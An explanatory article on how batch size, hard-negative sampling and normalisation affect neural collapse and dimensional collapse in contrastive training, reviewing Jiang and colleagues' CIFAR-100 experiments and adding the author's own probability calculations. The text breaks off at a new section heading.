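# Batch size, neural collapse and dimensional collapse in contrastive and supervised training

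## Batches, contrastive losses and the two kinds of collapse

A neural network for images turns each picture into a list of numbers, its representation, which one can treat as a point (or an arrow from the origin) in a space of two to a few thousand dimensions. Researchers have closely studied two ways that training can leave these points arranged. In neural collapse, all training images of a class end up at one point, and the points for the different classes are spread as evenly as possible. In dimensional collapse, the representations vary in far fewer directions than the space has. In many settings, neural collapse minimizes the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, while dimensional collapse is usually considered a fault. Batch size, the number of training examples processed together to compute one update, affects both kinds of collapse, and its effect depends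 considerably on the loss function.

### Batches, updates and epochs

A training step starts with a batch of B images from the training set. The network computes a representation of each image, and the loss function uses the results to compute a single number, the loss. Backpropagation then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight in the network, and the optimiser makes one update, a small change to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An epoch is one pass through the training set, so with n training images it contains about n/B updates.

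CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. A batch size of 512 gives 98 updates per epoch, and a batch size of 32 gives 1,563. After 400 epochs, the run with batches of 512 has made about 39,000 updates and the run with batches of 32 about 625,000, although both have gone through every image 400 times.

Batch size is hard to study in isolation because changing it changes other things too. A smaller batch brings more updates, each from a noisier estimate of the gradient, and practitioners usually change the learning rate (the size of the shift) along with it. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which became a common reference point for training without labels. Chen and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, about 1.28 million photographs in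 1,000 classes, at batch sizes from 256 to 8,192, with the learning rate set in proportion to the batch size. After 100 epochs the large batches had a clear advantage, but with longer training the gap shrank or vanished, provided the program drew new random batches. At equal epochs the small batches had received more updates, so a shortage of updates cannot explain why they lagged. Some of the gap did come from the learning rate, since a different scaling rule improved the small-batch runs. Chen and colleagues preferred the explanation that larger batches supply more negative examples, which requires a description of the loss to understand.

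### The contrastive loss

Contrastive training compares images with one another. The image in question is the anchor. A positive is an image whose representation should resemble the anchor's, and a negative is one whose representation should differ from it. Write z for the anchor's representation, z⁺ for the positive's and z₁⁻, …, zₖ⁻ for those of k negatives. Similarity is the inner product, which for vectors of length one equals the cosine of the angle between them. The most common contrastive loss, InfoNCE, is

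loss = −log { exp(z·z⁺/τ) / ( exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σₘ exp(z·zₘ⁻/τ) ) }

The fraction rises towards 1, and the loss falls towards 0, as the anchor grows more similar to its positive than to its negatives. The temperature τ sets how sharply differences in similarity count: the smaller it is, the more the closest negatives dominate the sum. Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives an equivalent form,

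loss = log ( 1 + Σₘ exp((z·zₘ⁻ − z·z⁺)/τ) )

which shows that only the differences between similarities matter. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning*, used this second form with τ = 1 and with an average over the negatives in place of the sum.

The negatives normally come from the same batch. SimCLR makes two altered copies, or views, of each of the N images in a batch by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The two views of an image are each other's positives, and the other 2(N − 1) views are negatives. A batch of 8,192 images therefore supplies 16,382 negatives per anchor, while a batch of 32 would supply 62. Batch size thus determines how many terms are in the denominator of the loss and how many different images they come from.

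### With labels, without labels, and cross-entropy

SimCLR uses no labels, so one photograph of a cat can serve as a negative for another. In supervised contrastive training, class labels decide which examples are positives and negatives. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) introduced the version now in general use. It treats every other example in the batch with the anchor's class label as a positive, computes the loss for each positive, and averages the results. With C classes, a random batch of N images gives each anchor about N/C such extra positives, so the number of positives also depends on batch size. The denominator of the loss includes every other example in the batch, even those from the anchor's class. Jiang and colleagues instead draw the negatives only from other classes.

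In most of their experiments on real images, Jiang and colleagues use class labels to pick the positive, even in the runs they call unsupervised. Those runs are unsupervised only in that the negatives are chosen without labels, so a negative may belong to the anchor's class or be the anchor itself.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, looks much the same on paper. The last layer of the network holds one weight vector w_c and one offset b_c per class, and for an image with representation h and correct class y

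loss = −log { exp(w_y·h + b_y) / Σ_c exp(w_c·h + b_c) }

Cross-entropy depends less on the batch than contrastive losses do because it compares each image with C weight vectors that are part of the network and present at every step, whichever images the batch holds. An image's loss does not depend on the other images in the batch unless the network uses batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales its inputs by the mean and variance of the batch.

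### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) first described neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, which studied classifiers trained with cross-entropy. They trained 480 networks of three types on seven image datasets, with a batch size of 256 on ImageNet and 128 elsewhere, and continued long after the networks classified every training image correctly. During this final phase, the representations of each class converged towards their average, the class mean. The class means, once centred on their common average, moved towards equal lengths and equal angles. The weight vectors of the last layer lined up with the class means, and the networks came to assign each example to the class with the nearest mean. Contrastive training has no last-layer classifier, so only the first two properties carry over directly. Neural collapse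 here therefore means that all examples of a class share one representation and the class means form a simplex arrangement.

A simplex arrangement consists of C unit vectors whose pairwise inner products all equal −1/(C − 1), which puts them as far apart as C equally spaced directions can be. If every pair of C unit vectors has the same inner product a, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)a. A squared length cannot be negative, so a is at least −1/(C − 1), with equality exactly when the vectors sum to zero.

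For C = 3, the inner product is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees, so the three arrows lie in a plane. For C = 4, the arrows point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. For C = 100, the inner products are −1/99, about −0.0101, and the angle is 90.6 degrees, only slightly more than a right angle.

Jiang and colleagues use three numbers to measure how far a network is from neural collapse, and all three are zero when the network reaches it. Here μ_j is the mean of class j.

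- Zero sum: the length of Σ μ_j, the sum of all class means.
- Unit norm: the average over classes of | ‖μ_j‖ − 1 |, the gap between a class mean's length and one.
- Equal inner products: the average over pairs of classes of | μ_j·μ_k + 1/(C − 1) |.

None of the three measures directly captures the spread within a class, but they can constrain it indirectly. Jiang and colleagues keep every representation within length one in their main experiments. An average of such vectors can have length one only if they all coincide, so a perfect unit-norm score means that all representations in each class are identical. If the representations have length exactly one, their average squared distance from the class mean is 1 − ‖μ_j‖². A perfect score on the third measure also implies perfect scores on the other two. If all inner products equal −1/(C − 1) and no class mean is longer than one, the calculation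 above shows that the class means have length one and sum to zero.

Away from the exact case the three can disagree badly, as a few artificial arrangements of 100 class means show.

| Arrangement of 100 class means | Zero sum | Unit norm | Equal inner products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex arrangement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length one, all at right angles | 10 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Length one, all on the same point | 100 | 0 | 1.010 |
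| All at the origin | 0 | 1 | 0.010 |

With many classes, a value of 0.01 for equal inner products is weak evidence of neural collapse by itself, because the value would be the same if all the class means were at the origin and so carried no information about class.

The case C = 3 also shows how labels affect the loss. Suppose a network has reached neural collapse, with τ = 1 and an average over many negatives. In supervised training, the anchor has inner product 1 with its positive and −1/2 with every negative, so the loss is log(1 + e^(−1.5)), or 0.2014. If the negatives are drawn without regard to labels, about a third of them share the anchor's class and have the same representation, and the loss is about 0.3935. Jiang and colleagues computed these values for their three-class synthetic data. Moving the representations cannot remove the extra 0.19 without breaking up the classes.

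Two qualifications matter for reading experiments. Neural collapse is a matter of degree; as *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes, its features appear before training error reaches zero and sharpen gradually afterwards. And it is a statement about training images. Papyan and colleagues saw test accuracy improve while collapse progressed, but *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse performance on new data or new tasks. A run that ends nearer to the simplex arrangement is therefore nearer to the optimum of its loss, which may or may not make it the better network. (The similarly named "model collapse" is unrelated: it is the decline of generative models that train on their own output.)

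### Dimensional collapse

To see how many directions a set of representations uses, one computes their covariance matrix,

Cov = (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ

where z̄ is the average representation, and looks at its singular values. Each singular value gives the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the largest is 1 and half of the others are a millionth, half of the space is empty for practical purposes.

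Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, found dimensional collapse in training that uses only positives. Such training can also collapse completely, with every image mapped to the same point and the loss trivially zero. They prevented complete collapse by rescaling each coordinate to a fixed variance, but in a two-dimensional test on CIFAR-10 the representations then fell onto a single line. In 128 dimensions, the average correlation between coordinates was 0.99, so the coordinates were nearly duplicates. Removing the correlations as well raised the accuracy of a simple classifier on top of the network from 70.85% to 84.41%.

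Representations can fail to fill the space even when negatives push them apart, as Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) showed in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*. They trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs, collected the 128-dimensional output vectors for the validation images, and found that some of the 128 singular values had dropped to practically zero.

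They proposed two causes. The first is strong augmentation, such as heavy cropping or recolouring. For a network with a single linear layer W, they showed that small-step gradient descent follows dW/dt = WX, where X is the covariance of the differences between images minus the covariance of the differences between views of one image. If augmentation changes images along some direction more than the images differ from each other along it, X has a negative eigenvalue λ, and the weight in that direction decays like exp(λt). It makes sense that this direction disappears, because it doesn't help the network recognise two views of the same image.

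The second cause operates even with mild augmentation, once the network has two or more layers. Jing and colleagues call it implicit regularisation, a bias that comes from the optimisation and not from any term in the loss. In their two-layer linear model, the singular values of the two weight matrices pair up, and each grows at a rate proportional to its own size times the square of its partner's, so directions that start small fall further behind the rest.

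Both derivations are for linear networks, and neither cause involves batch size. Jing and colleagues say the condition for collapse would be more complicated in nonlinear networks. Jiang and colleagues found experimentally that unsupervised contrastive training with uniformly sampled negatives did not produce dimensional collapse when the network started close to neural collapse. This is evidence against the idea that the loss itself makes dimensional collapse unavoidable. It seems compatible with the second cause, which concerns directions that start small and grow slowly, and so has little bearing on a network whose directions are all well developed at the start.

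The amount of dimensional collapse also depends on which layer one measures. SimCLR applies its loss to the output of a small extra network, the projector, which users discard after training. Jing and colleagues found that without a projector, the 2,048-dimensional representations that users keep undergo dimensional collapse, and ImageNet accuracy falls from 66.5% to 51.5%. With a projector, the collapse occurs mostly in the projector's output.

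### Where the two collapses meet

Neural collapse can itself be a case of dimensional collapse. The C vectors of a simplex arrangement sum to zero, so they span only C − 1 dimensions. With 10 classes in a 128-dimensional space, neural collapse maps every image to one of ten points that span 9 dimensions, leaving the other 119 empty. The singular values would show severe dimensional collapse even though the network has reached the optimum of its loss.

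Something close to this happens in practice. Wang and Palmer (2023), in *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning*, studied networks with 2,048-dimensional representations after supervised contrastive training. They found that most of the class information fitted into about as many dimensions as there were classes (10 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100), and that the fit improved during training.

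If the same network has exactly C − 1 dimensions, or 99 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the simplex arrangement fills the space evenly, and all 99 singular values of the covariance matrix of the class means equal 1/99. Neural collapse and dimensional collapse of the class means then cannot occur together. Jiang and colleagues used C − 1 dimensions in their experiments, which suits their definition of dimensional collapse. They consider only the covariance of the class means and call it collapsed when one or more singular values are zero or orders of magnitude below the largest. With 10 classes in 128 dimensions, every network would meet this definition, because ten centred points cannot span more than nine directions.

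A network can avoid dimensional collapse without reaching neural collapse. For example, its class means can occupy all 99 directions but be at uneven angles or not sum to zero. The simplex arrangement needs at least C − 1 dimensions. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 999, so they cannot form this arrangement in SimCLR's 128-dimensional output.

The phrase "dimensional collapse" is hard to interpret without knowing the number of classes, the number of dimensions, and whether the covariance matrix describes individual images or class means. In a balanced data set, the covariance over all images is the covariance of the class means plus the average covariance within classes, so the two matrices are equal when each class has shrunk to a point but can differ widely before that.

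### Hard negatives

Most negatives in a batch are easy: a picture of a lorry already lies far from an anchor that shows a cat, and pushing it further changes little. A hard negative is one whose representation is already close to the anchor's. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, proposed to favour such examples by giving each candidate negative x⁻ a sampling weight

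weight ∝ exp(β × similarity), with similarity = z·z⁻

The hardness β is zero or positive, and zero gives uniform sampling. A negative at similarity 0.5 gets 12 times the weight of one at similarity 0 when β = 5, about 150 times when β = 10, and more than three million times when β = 30. At β = 30, sampling effectively chooses only the nearest negative.

Both methods use only the negatives already in the batch and don't search the training set for hard examples. Robinson and colleagues reweight these negatives, which takes two extra lines of code, while Jiang and colleagues sample from them with probability weighted by the same factor. If no image in the batch resembles the anchor, a high β only concentrates the weight on the most similar of the easy negatives.

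Hardness is also closely related to temperature. Even with uniform sampling, the gradient of the contrastive loss weights each negative in proportion to exp(similarity/τ), so a low temperature favours hard negatives. Jiang and colleagues fix τ at 1 to study β separately, which favours hard negatives less than the usual settings do. Chen and colleagues reached 64.4% on ImageNet with τ = 0.1 and 58.0% with τ = 1. A lower temperature may therefore have achieved some of what a higher β achieves at τ = 1.

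Without labels, a high β is risky because the images closest to the anchor often belong to its class, and pushing them away works against grouping the class together. Robinson and colleagues subtract an estimate of the same-class images' contribution, but this correction is only approximate and gets worse as β rises. Labels remove the risk. Robinson and colleagues also proved that, in the idealised limit of infinitely many negatives, all from other classes, and unlimited hardness, the optimum puts each class on a single point and places each point as far as possible from its nearest neighbour. The simplex arrangement solves that problem when the classes are equally frequent and there are enough dimensions.

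### The free-vector model

Most theorems about which arrangement of representations minimises a loss rely on a simplification that Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) introduced in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. They called it the "unconstrained features model"; here it is called the free-vector model. It leaves out the network and optimises the representations directly, as though a network could map each training image to any vector. In their smallest example, three classes of three examples each in 15 dimensions with a squared-error loss, gradient descent from a start near zero approached neural collapse. The original work concerned classifiers, but the model also applies to contrastive losses, where the effect of batches becomes a geometric question about where the vectors end up, given which ones meet in which batches. The model ignores the content of the images. It is defined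 only on the training set and, as Mixon and colleagues say, cannot generalise to a test set. It also allows two nearly identical images to be represented on opposite sides of the space, which a real network can hardly do. A result in this model identifies the optimum, but experiments are needed to show whether a real network reaches it from random initial weights with batches of 32 or 512 images.

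## CIFAR-100 trained with hard negatives at batch sizes of 512, 64 and 32

Ruijie Jiang, Thuan Nguyen, Shuchin Aeron and Prakash Ishwar combined class labels with hard negatives in *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2022). In November 2023 they posted *On neural and dimensional collapse in supervised and unsupervised contrastive learning*, which proves theorems about the arrangement that minimises a contrastive loss and tests on images whether real networks reach it. The revised version, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepted in April 2025, also compares batch sizes of 512, 64 and 32. Networks trained with batches of 512 or 64 came close to neural collapse when the negatives were suitably hard, but those trained with batches of 32 mostly did not.

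### How the runs worked

Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, with 99 output dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes in CIFAR-100. Most runs used unit-ball normalisation, which rescales any output vector longer than one to length one and leaves the rest unchanged. The main experiments ran for 400 epochs at a batch size of 512. The optimiser was Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay (a common penalty on large weights). They tried hardness values of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 30, each with supervised and with unsupervised negatives.

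For every pair of images in the batch that share a class, the program takes one as the anchor and the other as the positive, and draws 256 negatives. It also pairs each image with itself, so an image that is the only one of its class in the batch has only itself as a positive. Supervised runs draw the negatives from the other classes in the batch, while unsupervised runs draw them from the whole batch. The program computes the contrastive loss for each pair, then averages it over each anchor's positives and then over all anchors.

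Since the draws are independent, the same image can appear many times among the 256. A batch of 32 images therefore still supplies 256 negatives for every pair, but at most 31 different ones in a supervised run. A smaller batch reduces the variety of images in the loss's sum but not the number of terms, whereas in SimCLR it reduces the number of terms. Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of draws between 32 and 512, and the results changed only slightly, so a shortage of terms is unlikely to explain what happens at small batch sizes.

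### The optimum, with and without hard negatives

Hard-negative sampling never gives a lower loss than uniform sampling for the same representations (their Theorem 1), because negatives more similar to the anchor add more to the loss and are more likely to be drawn. Suppose an anchor has similarity 1 to its positive, and a single negative is drawn at similarity either 0.5 or −0.5. The loss is 0.474 with the closer negative and 0.201 with the other, so uniform sampling gives an average of 0.338. Hard-negative sampling at β = 5 makes the closer negative 148 times as likely as the other, which raises the average to 0.472. If all negatives are equally similar to the anchor, both sampling methods give the same loss.

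Theorem 2 gives the optimum of the supervised loss for C equally frequent classes and representations of length at most one. The proof has three steps.

1. The similarity z·z⁺ is at most 1, so putting 1 in its place can only lower the loss.
2. The loss is a convex function of the similarities to the negatives, so its average is at least as large as its value at the average similarity (Jensen's inequality).
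3. Averaged over all pairs of different classes, the similarity is (‖Σ μ_j‖² − Σ ‖μ_j‖²) / (C(C − 1)). The sum of the class means has a squared length of at least zero and no class mean is longer than one, so this average is at least −1/(C − 1).

The exponent in the loss therefore averages at least −1/(C − 1) − 1 = −C/(C − 1), and the loss is at least log(1 + exp(−C/(C − 1))). All three steps hold with equality only at neural collapse. There, every negative has the same similarity to the anchor, so hard sampling doesn't change the loss. Everywhere else, the hard loss is at least as high as the plain one. Neural collapse is therefore the optimum at every hardness, and the minimum loss is the same.

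For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, that number is log(1 + exp(−100/99)), or 0.31056, which Jiang and colleagues print as 0.3105. Their result also covers other convex losses that increase with each difference in similarity, and they extend it to training in batches.

Theorem 3 concerns negatives drawn without labels. Neural collapse again minimises the plain loss, though the minimum is higher because some negatives share the anchor's class. The theorem also assumes that the anchor and its positive are drawn independently from their class. This holds when the positive is picked by its label, but not when the two are altered copies of one photograph.

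Jiang and colleagues leave the optimum for hard negatives without labels as an open problem. A short calculation shows the difficulty. In a network at neural collapse with 100 equal classes, uniform sampling takes one negative in 100 from the anchor's own class. These negatives have similarity 1 to the anchor and all others have −1/99, so hard-negative sampling raises the share from the anchor's own class to 61% at β = 5 and to 99.6% at β = 10, where almost nothing keeps the classes apart.

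Theorems 2 and 3 require classes of equal size. CIFAR-100 meets this condition, with 500 training images per class. *Neural and Minority Collapse in Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, 2025) covers classes of unequal size, for which the optimal class means need not form a simplex.

### Batches of 512

Supervised training with batches of 512 reached the following losses after 400 epochs.

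| Hardness β | Loss reached | Excess over the minimum of 0.31056 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3384 | 0.0278 |
| 2 | 0.3603 | 0.0497 |
| 5 | 0.3106 | less than 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.3107 | 0.0001 |
| 30 | 0.3222 | 0.0116 |

At β = 5 and β = 10, the networks were at the minimum or within rounding error of it, and the class means nearly formed a simplex. Jiang and colleagues also describe the β = 30 network as approaching neural collapse. The network trained with uniform sampling clearly fell short of neural collapse, since the sum of its class means did not approach zero and their inner products did not approach a common value.

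The loss is higher at β = 2 than at β = 0, which uses no hard negatives, but the network trained at β = 2 may still have been nearer to neural collapse. Each row seems to give the loss at that run's own hardness, in which case the losses are not directly comparable. By Theorem 1, the hard loss of an imperfect arrangement is at least as high as its plain loss, and usually higher.

Without hard negatives, the class means also suffered dimensional collapse. The plain loss does little to prevent this. If every class shrinks to a point and the 100 points spread as evenly as possible over only 20 of the 99 dimensions, the loss is about 0.316, less than 2% above the minimum. Over ten dimensions, it is about 0.322. The actual network's loss of 0.3384 would correspond to four or five dimensions, although some of the excess over the minimum may come from spread within the classes.

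Hard sampling increases the loss from crowding because it favors negatives from classes that are close together. The ten-dimensional arrangement has a loss of roughly 0.4 at β = 5, and its excess over the minimum is several times as large as under uniform sampling. This may partly explain why hard negatives helped. Jiang and colleagues list the effect of hard negatives on the course of training as an open question.

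The representations were also more useful at β = 5 and β = 10, where accuracy on test images was more than 40 percentage points higher than at β = 0 in both supervised and unsupervised training.

A gap that large suggests the baseline was unusually weak, and the fixed temperature of 1 is a likely reason. At that temperature, sampling and gradient together weight a negative by exp((β + 1) × similarity). Uniform sampling at temperature τ gives the same relative weights when 1/τ = β + 1, so SimCLR's temperature of 0.1 favours close negatives about as strongly as β = 9 does here. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary supervised contrastive training, which has an adjustable temperature and no added hard negatives, as approaching neural collapse in practice. The failure at β = 0 is therefore probably due to the temperature of 1 rather than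 a general property of supervised contrastive training.

In the unsupervised runs, only a hardness of β = 5 worked well. Higher values moved the class means further from the simplex arrangement than uniform sampling did but reduced dimensional collapse, so a network can move away from both kinds of collapse at once.

The effect of hard negatives also depended on the data. On a synthetic set of three classes with 100 random points each, Jiang and colleagues found that supervised training reached the minimum at every hardness, including zero. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, dimensional collapse was much milder than on CIFAR-100, and any hardness above zero moved supervised training towards neural collapse. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, uniform sampling led to dimensional collapse, while hardness values of 5, 10 and 30 came close to neural collapse. They suggest the number of classes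 as a reason for the difference between the two CIFAR sets, but the images differ too, so the experiments don't isolate its effect. When they replaced the exponential sampling weight with a polynomial one that grows much more slowly, the pattern was much the same, so the exact formula seems not to matter much.

### Restarting from a nearly collapsed network

To find out why uniform sampling failed on CIFAR-100 even though neural collapse is the optimum of its loss, Jiang and colleagues trained a network with labels at β = 10 until it had almost reached neural collapse. They then started ten further runs of 400 epochs from its weights, one for each combination of hardness and type of negatives. The table gives the three measures of distance from neural collapse for the starting network and seven of the ten runs.

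| Continued training | Zero sum | Unit norm | Equal inner products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 0.012 | 0.00000002 | 0.004 |
| Supervised, β = 0 | 0.006 | 0.00000002 | 0.007 |
| Supervised, β = 10 | 0.007 | 0.00000002 | 0.002 |
| Supervised, β = 30 | 0.004 | 0.00000002 | 0.001 |
| Unsupervised, β = 0 | 0.005 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
| Unsupervised, β = 5 | 0.004 | 0.0014 | 0.002 |
| Unsupervised, β = 10 | 0.093 | 0.0015 | 0.047 |
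| Unsupervised, β = 30 | 0.761 | 0.0008 | 0.586 |

With uniform sampling and labels, the network kept the simplex arrangement through 400 epochs of training, so a ResNet-50 can evidently produce that arrangement for CIFAR-100. The architecture, loss and optimiser were the same as in the run that ended in dimensional collapse, and only the initial weights differed. If the plain loss had favoured some arrangement in fewer dimensions, the network would have had ample time to move towards it. The difficulty is in reaching the optimum from random weights. The run that started from random weights ended at a loss of 0.3384, well above the minimum, so it had not found another optimum.

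The restart does not show what stops the network on the way. It may settle into a poor local minimum, which is how Jiang and colleagues described the dimensionally collapsed solutions in 2023. Or it may still be moving very slowly across a region where the loss is almost flat. The small penalty for using only 10 or 20 dimensions makes slow progress plausible, and a much longer run at β = 0 would help decide between these explanations. There is also a slight sign in the table that the pressure is weak, since the inner products became a little less even under uniform sampling, from 0.004 to 0.007, but more even at β = 10 and β = 30.

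For unsupervised training with high hardness, the restart supports the opposite conclusion. At β = 30 the network left neural collapse even though it had started there, so a bad starting point cannot be the explanation. The class means still had lengths close to one, so each class remained a tight cluster, and they still roughly balanced around the origin. But their inner products differed from their neural-collapse values by 0.586 on average. For unit vectors that balance, a difference that large is possible only if nearly all the variation is concentrated in very few directions, effectively fewer than three. Tight classes in so few directions are what one would expect if nearly all the sampled negatives came from the anchor's own class.

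### Normalisation and the choice of positives

Theorem 2 assumes that no representation is longer than one. Without this limit, a network can lower the loss by making its vectors longer. Doubling every length at neural collapse multiplies all inner products by four and cuts the loss from 0.311 to 0.017 without changing the directions. When Jiang and colleagues removed the normalisation, no run reached neural collapse at any hardness, and all suffered dimensional collapse. Removing it made dimensional collapse milder for uniform sampling but more severe for hard negatives. Fixing every vector's length at exactly one gave results close to those with a maximum length of one.

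Jiang and colleagues also replaced the label-based positives with SimCLR's method, which pairs two random alterations of the same image. None of these runs reached neural collapse, whatever the hardness and whether or not the negatives were supervised, but hard negatives still reduced dimensional collapse. Results were nearly the same with SimCLR's own loss and with the loss over 256 negatives, so they attribute the failure to how the positives were chosen.

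This is less obvious for supervised negatives, because Theorem 2 does not require independent positives. Neural collapse remains the optimum as long as the alterations never make images of different classes coincide. In the synthetic data, supervised runs reached neural collapse with positives that were only noisy copies of the same point. On CIFAR-100, the difficulty may again be finding the optimum. If a photograph's only positive is another version of itself, the loss never directly pulls two different photographs of a class together. They can come together only indirectly, for instance because the same negatives push both away. Much the same applies to an anchor with no other image of its class in a small batch, even when the program uses labels.

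### Batches of 64 and 32

Jiang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with smaller batches, using the unit ball and random initial weights. They report the results in an appendix and more briefly in the main text.

| Batch size | Supervised: near neural collapse at | Unsupervised: near neural collapse at |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | β = 5, 10, 30 | β = 5 |
| 64 | β = 5, 10, 30 | β = 5 |
| 32 | β = 30 only (appendix); none (main text) | none |

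The same settings achieved neural collapse at batch sizes of 512 and 64, but all or nearly all of them failed at 32. Training with labels at β = 5 and β = 10 no longer achieved it, nor did training without labels at β = 5. Jiang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of supervised training at β = 30. In the appendix, they write that it still achieved neural collapse, but in section 5.6 of the main text they write that "NC is no longer observed", with no exception. The appendix is more specific and accompanies the plotted results, so it probably deserves more weight, but the conflict may well mean that the result was borderline.

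If the appendix is right, the most useful hardness also changed with batch size. At a batch size of 512, β = 30 left the largest excess loss of the three successful settings, but at 32 it was the only one that succeeded. A possible explanation is that smaller batches rarely contain a negative close to the anchor, so sampling must concentrate more on the closest one available, but a single run is weak evidence for this.

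Jiang and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may explain the failure. A batch of 32 contains at most 32 of the 100 classes, so each update moves an anchor away from only a minority of the other classes and provides no information about the rest. Koromilas and colleagues make the related statistical point that a batch with fewer negatives gives a worse estimate of the loss over the whole data set.

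CIFAR-10 would test whether missing classes are the problem, because a batch of 32 images usually contains nearly all of the dataset's 10 classes. If they are, supervised training on CIFAR-10 should reach neural collapse at a batch size of 32 with the same hardness values that work at 512. Jiang and colleagues report the batch-size comparison only for CIFAR-100.

### What else changed with the batch size

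Jiang and colleagues compare three batch sizes on one data set and report neither repeated runs nor error bars, so the reader cannot tell how much the outcome at β = 30 with batches of 32 depends on the random initial weights. They also judge "near" neural collapse from how the three measures change during training, without a fixed threshold. The measure of equal inner products needs particular care with 100 classes, because even class means at right angles score only 0.01.

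The paper also does not give the number of epochs or updates for the smaller batches. If training still lasted 400 epochs, the runs with batches of 32 made 16 times as many updates as the runs with batches of 512, so too few updates would probably not explain the failure. If the number of updates was kept equal instead, the runs with batches of 32 saw each image only 25 times, and insufficient training is a serious possibility.

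The learning rate raises a similar problem. A gradient from 32 images is noisier than one from 512, and Adam keeps its steps at roughly the scale set by the learning rate even when much of the gradient is noise. At an unchanged rate of 0.001, a network might get close to neural collapse but never settle there. This would look like a failure in all three measures, but lowering the learning rate towards the end of training could fix it without changing the batch size or the number of classes in each batch. Jiang and colleagues do not report trying this.

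Batch normalisation, which the standard ResNet-50 uses throughout, is another complication. It relies on averages over the batch, which fluctuate more with 32 images than with 512. Independently of the negatives, this makes it harder for the network to send every image of a class to exactly the same point.

One experiment could separate most of these possibilities. It would compute batch normalisation and the gradient over 512 images, but divide the images into 16 groups of 32 and compare each anchor only with positives and negatives from its own group. If neural collapse still did not occur, the restricted comparisons would be the cause. If it did occur, noise or batch normalisation would be the better explanation. The existing results support the conclusion that the settings which worked on CIFAR-100 at batch sizes of 512 and 64 mostly stopped working at 32, but they do not establish the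 cause.

These results also provide little evidence about dimensional collapse. Jiang and colleagues plot the singular values for the smaller batches, but they don't report the values or state whether dimensions disappeared. A network that doesn't reach neural collapse may have lost dimensions, but it may just as well have class means that fill the whole space at uneven angles, or too much spread within classes. These faults would need different remedies.

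### The conjecture about very large batches

Jiang and colleagues suspect that very large batches could also hinder neural collapse. A large batch contains many images of each class, and they argue that a network may need more capacity to map them all to one point. If so, a bigger network would solve the problem. They did not test this idea. Their largest batch size was 512, and it gave good results.

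A weakness in this argument is that the capacity a network needs for neural collapse depends on the data set, not the batch size. The network must map all 500 training images of each CIFAR-100 class to one point, whether a batch contains five of them or all 500. Batch size could still affect how easily training reaches collapse, but that would be a different mechanism from the one proposed.

The closest evidence for harm from large batches comes from a rather different setting. *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) reports experiments with supervised contrastive training on two classes of unequal size, in which larger batches usually made performance slightly worse. The paper proposes that a larger batch gives each example more positives, and that the stronger pull between them leads to a harmful collapse of the representations. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, expect large batches to prevent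 the network from collapsing fully. According to *A Tale of Two Classes*, larger batches do not have this drawback on balanced data sets with many classes, the category to which CIFAR-100 belongs.

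## What a small batch leaves out: classes, classmates and hard negatives

Jiang and colleagues suggest that neural collapse mostly failed at a batch size of 32 because each anchor was compared with images from only a few of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. A batch of 32 also leaves most anchors without a classmate (another image of their own class) to move towards, a shortage they do not discuss. The calculations below use elementary probability to show the size of both shortages and do not come from any of the papers. They assume that all classes are equally common and that the program draws its batches at random, which fits CIFAR-100 closely.

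### Classes

A random image falls outside a given class with probability 0.99, so a batch of N images contains none of that class with probability 0.99^N. The expected number of classes present is 100(1 − 0.99^N). An anchor has a classmate (another image of its class) among the other N − 1 images with probability 1 − 0.99^(N−1).

| | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes present, on average | 27.5 | 47.4 | 99.4 |
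| Chance that an anchor has a classmate | 27% | 47% | 99% |
| Classmates per anchor, on average | 0.31 | 0.63 | 5.1 |
| Different images among 256 uniform draws from other classes | 31 | 61 | 201 |

The second row also gives the chance that an anchor's batch includes any given other class. CIFAR-100 has five classes of trees: maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. Maples may be the hardest negatives for a picture of an oak, but an oak's batch of 32 has a 73% chance of containing no maples and a 28% chance of containing no other kind of tree.

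Theorists often assume that every batch contains every class. *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data* (2026) makes this assumption but notes that practical batches may not satisfy it. With 100 classes, only about 55% of random batches of 512 contain them all, and batches of 32 or 64 are too small to do so.

But a class missing from a batch misses only that update. In one epoch, two given classes appear together in about 115 of the 1,563 batches of 32, 174 of the 781 batches of 64, and 97 of the 98 batches of 512. So oaks and maples share at least as many updates per epoch at the small batch sizes as at 512, although fewer images take part each time. With uniform sampling, the average push between two classes is nearly the same at every batch size, and a small batch mainly adds noise. Missing classes can do more lasting damage only if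 some part of training depends on which images are in the batch together, as hard-negative sampling does.

### The limit on hardness

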